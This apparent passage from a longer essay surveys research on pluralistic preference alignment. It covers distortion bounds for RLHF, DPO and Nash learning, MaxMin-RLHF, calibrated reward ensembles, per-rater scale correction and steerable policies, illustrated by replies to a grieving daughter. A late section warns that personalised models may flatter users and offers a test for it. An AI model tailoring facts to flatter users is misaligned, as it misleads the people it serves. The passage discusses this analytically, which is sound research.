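One defence of pooling is that it at least serves people well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) tested this claim mathematically in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio, across populations, of the highest average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means some population gets only half the average utility it could have had.

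They assume that each person's utility for a reply lies between 0 and 1, that each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry formula of their own, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons for a single prompt. A parameter, here called b, measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. At b = 5, someone comparing a perfect reply with a worthless one picks the perfect one 99.3% of the time. For large b, the worst cases are as follows:

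| Method | Free to move any distance from the starting model | Kept close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about b/2 | At least about b/2 |
| Nash learning | About b/2 | About b/2 |
| Reward model with reinforcement learning, or DPO | At least about b, at most a multiple of b² | Grows exponentially with b, or has no limit |

The first row shows that some loss is unavoidable. At b = 5, their formula gives a minimum distortion of 2.5, so every method has some population for which it achieves only about 39% of the highest possible average. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A person who cares a great deal and a person who cares moderately both choose their favourite nearly every time, so the data barely distinguish them.

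Nash learning reaches the lowest distortion possible. It learns to predict how often people would prefer one reply to another, rather than giving each reply a single score. It then trains towards a model whose replies would lose no more than half the time against any other model's. This helps when majority preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because the trained model then mixes the three. The last row is worse because a reward model can misestimate how much better one reply is than another, and the limit on how far the model may move makes that error increase distortion.

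These are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility any real model loses. A method with low distortion can also still serve minorities badly. In the example of the two groups of mourners, the religious reply wins 58% of comparisons, so Nash learning without a penalty for moving away from the starting model would always give everyone that reply. The method with the best guarantee for average utility would therefore serve the 40% even worse than ordinary training does.

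### Why it pays to know who made two choices

A pooled rate of 58% can come from very different populations. Everyone might choose religious replies 58% of the time, or two opposed groups might choose them 90% and 10% of the time. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart with only one comparison from each person.

Asking each person to judge two similar pairs can help distinguish a population where everyone leans slightly the same way from one split into two opposed groups. If everyone has a 58% chance of choosing the same option, a person's two choices will agree about 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). If one group chooses that option 90% of the time and the other 10%, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Halpern and colleagues' survey describes proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, after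 which a developer can optimise for any notion of fairness it chooses. The extra comparisons help little if the dataset doesn't record that the same person made them. Gölz and colleagues show that collecting more comparisons per person does not lower the b/2 limit for methods that pool them in the usual ways.

According to the survey, several prominent projects discard even more by replacing each pair's votes with the majority's choice before training. A 58% majority becomes 100%, leaving no record of the disagreement in the data. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, this did worse than keeping every rating.

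### Alignment as linear social choice

Real reward models score features that many replies share, such as warmth, length or references to God, because they cannot score each reply separately. Linear social choice studies a simple version of this, in which a list of numbers describes each reply, a person's utility is a weighted sum of those numbers, and people differ only in their weights.

Training can override even a unanimous preference. The survey describes a 2024 proof by Luise Ge and others that Bradley–Terry training, and a broad family of similar methods, can rank B above A even though every annotator prefers A. One set of weights has to fit every comparison at once, and the fit may misrank a pair whose replies differ only slightly in their features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that Ge and others had to adapt a different voting rule to guarantee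 agreement with unanimous preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model, on both synthetic and real data. Both methods still produce a single reward, though one that better respects what people agree on.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setting to compare ways of handling conflict. It summarises a model by its "impact", a list of numbers recording how strongly the model's choices lean towards each feature, averaged over the questions it will face. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature. A welfare of zero means the model does no better for that person than choosing at random.

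This makes some hard problems easier to solve. A developer can maximise average welfare subject to a limit, such as that no group may do worse than it would under random choice. If the reply to the daughter were the only question, that limit would force the coin toss again, because any gain for one group would be a loss for the other. Over many questions, a group that loses on prayer might gain on frankness about illness, if it cares more about that. This exchange is fair under the calculation, though a devout person may not consider it fair.

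The framework also covers random dictatorship, a rule that draws one participant by lot and follows that person's preferences. Nobody can manipulate it by lying, because a lie matters only if the liar is drawn, and then it produces a worse result for them. In the mourners' case, the model would give the religious reply 60% of the time instead of 96%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can deliver the same expected welfare as the lottery. All of this assumes that the developer knows each participant's weights and that the features capture everything people care about, and neither is true of today's preference data.

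### Four remedies and the data they need

Developers have several alternatives to a single averaged reward. They serve different aims, and which one to use depends partly on what data the developer recorded.

| Method | What it does | Form of pluralism | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group training | Trains one model for whichever group it currently serves worst | None directly, though it can favour replies that cover several views | Several comparisons per annotator, linked by an ID or a group label |
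| Calibrated ensemble | Trains several reward models whose votes match the annotators' split | Distributional; also Overton or steerable, depending on how the developer uses it | Several annotators per comparison, no IDs |
| Per-rater adjustment | Corrects for how each person uses the rating scale | None by itself | Several ratings per person, with IDs |
| Steerable policy | Learns the main ways in which people differ, then places a new user among them | Steerable | Comparisons with or without IDs, and a few answers from each new user |

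### Worst-group training

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts annotators into groups without using demographics. It starts with two or more reward models, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats. In their test with 60 simulated users, the groups were correct after four rounds. The method then trains the language model, at each step improving the reward of the group whose reward is lowest.

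In a small experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that ran long, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. A test with a larger model used three pairs of conflicting preferences, and GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. For the group that was the minority in the unbalanced tests, MaxMin's answers won 56–60% of comparisons, while those from a single reward trained on ten times as much majority data as minority data won only 45–46%. A single reward trained on equal numbers from both groups, as MaxMin was, is a fairer comparison, and it won 52–54%. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 14 points because there were only 50 test prompts.

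A review can be both short and positive, so one review can please everybody. But the religious and secular replies to the daughter are incompatible. If both groups care equally, the worst-off group does best when the model gives each reply half the time, which is also what equal weights produced. Worst-group training helps most when there is a good compromise that the majority has no reason to look for, such as a reply that offers both prayer and the name of a counsellor.

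A developer can also use a rule between optimising for the average and optimising for the worst-off group. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes building a small portfolio of models that together come close to the best result under many such rules. Decision-makers can then compare how these models behave before choosing a formula for fairness.

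### Several rewards that reproduce the split

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of them, called an ensemble. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the share of the weight on reward models that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. For the two replies to the daughter, reward models with 58% of the weight would score the religious one higher, and the rest would score the secular one higher. The developer trains a separate language model on each reward, and can then show users all the answers, let them pick a model whose outlook they like, or choose a model at random in proportion to its weight.

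The method needs several annotators for each comparison but no information about who they are. It trains the first reward model on the vote shares, the second on the remaining error, and so on, readjusting the weights each time. The researchers prove that the number of reward models needed depends on the desired accuracy, not on the size of the population.

The experiments used reward models built on Llama 3 8B and four datasets, three with human judgements and one with scores from models. On prompts held out from training, two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than the best possible single reward that always sides with the majority. The benefit of adding reward models tapered off after about six.

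That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because a reward that always favors the majority treats a 58% majority as 100%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can represent 58% exactly, with a reward gap of 0.32. The ensemble's advantage is in fine-tuning, which magnifies that gap into a 96% preference. An ensemble keeps the disagreement in separate models, where fine-tuning cannot average it. The researchers did not test this by fine-tuning. They used each reward model to rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings differed.

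Without IDs, the method also cannot identify which opinions go together. Many different ensembles fit the same vote shares, so a single member might combine a Catholic view of funerals with an atheist's view of marriage. This is a serious weakness in a steerable model, where a Catholic user expects one coherent outlook, but it does no harm when a developer only wants the right overall spread of answers.

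### Adjusting for each rater

Some apparent disagreement comes from how people use a scale. One person gives a good answer 60 points and another gives it 95. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting two numbers to each person, after training an ordinary reward model on everyone:

rating = slope × reward + offset

The offset measures how generous a person's ratings are, and the slope measures how far apart they place good and bad answers. Because estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, the method moves each person's offset and slope towards the average. It gives the person's own figure a weight of τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² measures how much people really differ and V measures how uncertain that person's figure is. If τ² and V are equal, the result is halfway between the person's figure and the average.

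Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM participants by predicting ratings held out from each person. The typical error fell 8.6%, from 25.5 points on the 100-point scale to 23.3. Fitting each person separately, without moving the estimates towards the average, gave an error of 23.7. Much of the improvement came from the offsets, since part of it remained when Raj scrambled the reward scores so that they carried no information.

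Accuracy at predicting which of two answers a person preferred stayed at exactly 68.3% after the adjustment, because stretching or shifting a scale with a positive slope doesn't change the order of the answers. The believer and the atheist therefore still get the same ranking. The method cleans up ratings before a developer looks for real differences, but it cannot represent them. Raj also checked whether six recorded traits, including age, region and politics, could replace the individual estimates. Only gender had a statistically reliable effect. It affected only the offset and explained 1.8% of the variation.

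*BA-DPO* (2026), which removes individual annotators' systematic biases during DPO training, points out that someone has to specify which features count as bias and which as quality, because the data alone cannot settle it. A preference for long answers may be a bias, but whoever specifies the biases could also include a preference for answers that mention God. The paper also recommends treating annotator IDs and the estimates attached to them as personal data.

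### Steering towards one user

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn a personal reward for a new user who has no history. The method turns each behaviour that annotators compared into a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected behaviour's list from the preferred one's. It then finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. For replies to mourners, one such direction might run from secular to religious. The new user answers a few comparisons, and the method builds their reward by giving more weight to the directions that predict those answers. The developer can use annotators' IDs to learn better lists, but the method also works without them.

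The experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models. In one, users wanted a car on a motorway to strike different balances between speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. Others involved a robot arm, a humanoid and a kitchen. Kalra and colleagues report that their method predicted new users' choices better than an earlier one that requires IDs, and took far fewer resources to train. It also adapted to users whose preferences lay outside the range in the training data. It is unknown whether these results carry over to conversation. Speed and lane position are easy to measure, but people's differences over a condolence message may not be reducible to a few dimensions.

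A little information from a user can still reveal a lot about her preferences. In the example with two groups, a mourner who chooses a secular reply once has an 86% chance of belonging to the second group, and one who does so twice has a 98% chance. Real people are less consistent, but demographic labels rarely predict preferences nearly this well. Asking someone in distress directly whether she would like the reply to draw on her faith is kinder than giving her a series of comparisons, and it gives the model the same information.

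### Checking the result for each group

A developer should hold out some raters as well as some prompts, because Orlikowski and colleagues' models appeared to benefit from demographic information until they were tested on unfamiliar raters. Testing on new prompts from familiar raters shows whether the method has learned those raters' tastes, and testing on new raters shows whether it has learned anything about similar people. Raj's adjustment can pass only the first test, because it needs earlier ratings from each person. Wu and Bodhwani suggest also holding out whole groups and combinations of traits.

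Evaluations should report accuracy separately for each group. In the mourners' example, a reward model that always favours the religious reply is right 58% of the time overall, but 90% of the time for one group and 10% for the other. A model that is given the user's group can reach 90% for both.

To check the language model itself, the developer can sample many answers to the same prompt, label the kind of reply each one gives, and compare the shares with people's choices. A standard measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. This distance can be small even when the model never gives an answer that some people choose, so the developer should also count missing answers separately. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The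 distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten wants.

A steerable model needs a different test, because steering can move its answers in the right direction and still make them less accurate. Suppose 57% of a group prefers the reply with prayer, and a model gives that reply 50% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told that the user belongs to the group. Steering has increased the error from 7 percentage points to 33. Wu and Bodhwani recommend comparing the default and steered versions with the same human data, and including questions on which groups hardly differ. If the model's answers diverge on those questions too, steering is producing differences that the human data don't show.

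Developers can run part of this check before fine-tuning. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and compared their scores with the answers of 60 groups. Some models matched people better overall than others, but they tended to match the same groups well and the same groups badly. Some also scored stereotyped answers highly. Elle found no evidence that adding instructions or examples to the prompt corrected these biases, which is a reason to fix the training data or the training method instead.

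### Flattery, stereotypes and preferences nobody should serve

A model that gives all users the answers they would choose may just flatter them. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit it. The risk depends on which answers change with the user. The daughter's faith is a good reason to change the reply if she asks how to mourn, but not if she asks whether the hospital gave her father the right dose of morphine. A developer can test for this by asking the same factual question on behalf of users with different stated values and checking that the facts in the replies stay the same.

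Stereotyping has a similar remedy. A steerable model should rely on what a user has said or chosen, and should be easy to correct.

Other preferences are objectionable in themselves. Suppose 10% of annotators like replies that sneer at other people's religions. Worst-group training could make matters worse because it prioritizes the least satisfied group, even if that group is dissatisfied because the model doesn't produce such insults. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly warn that methods that account for how strongly people hold their preferences could give influence to people with extreme views.

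Averaging does not solve this problem either, because the 10% still shift the single reward slightly in their direction, and nobody can see that they have. If their preference has its own reward model, the developer can examine that model and leave it out. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues show how to remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population while keeping the ensemble nearly calibrated. But their rule measures how rare a view is, not how harmful, so it could remove an unusual but decent outlook and keep a cruel one that differs from the majority on only a few subjects. The researchers accept that on highly contested questions a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than mirroring the public, and that an apparently neutral answer can also be biased.

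Someone therefore has to judge the views themselves. The limits on harm that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose could help, but they cover only the welfare of people whose preferences the developer has recorded, so if no member of the insulted religion is in the pool, the insult counts as harmless.
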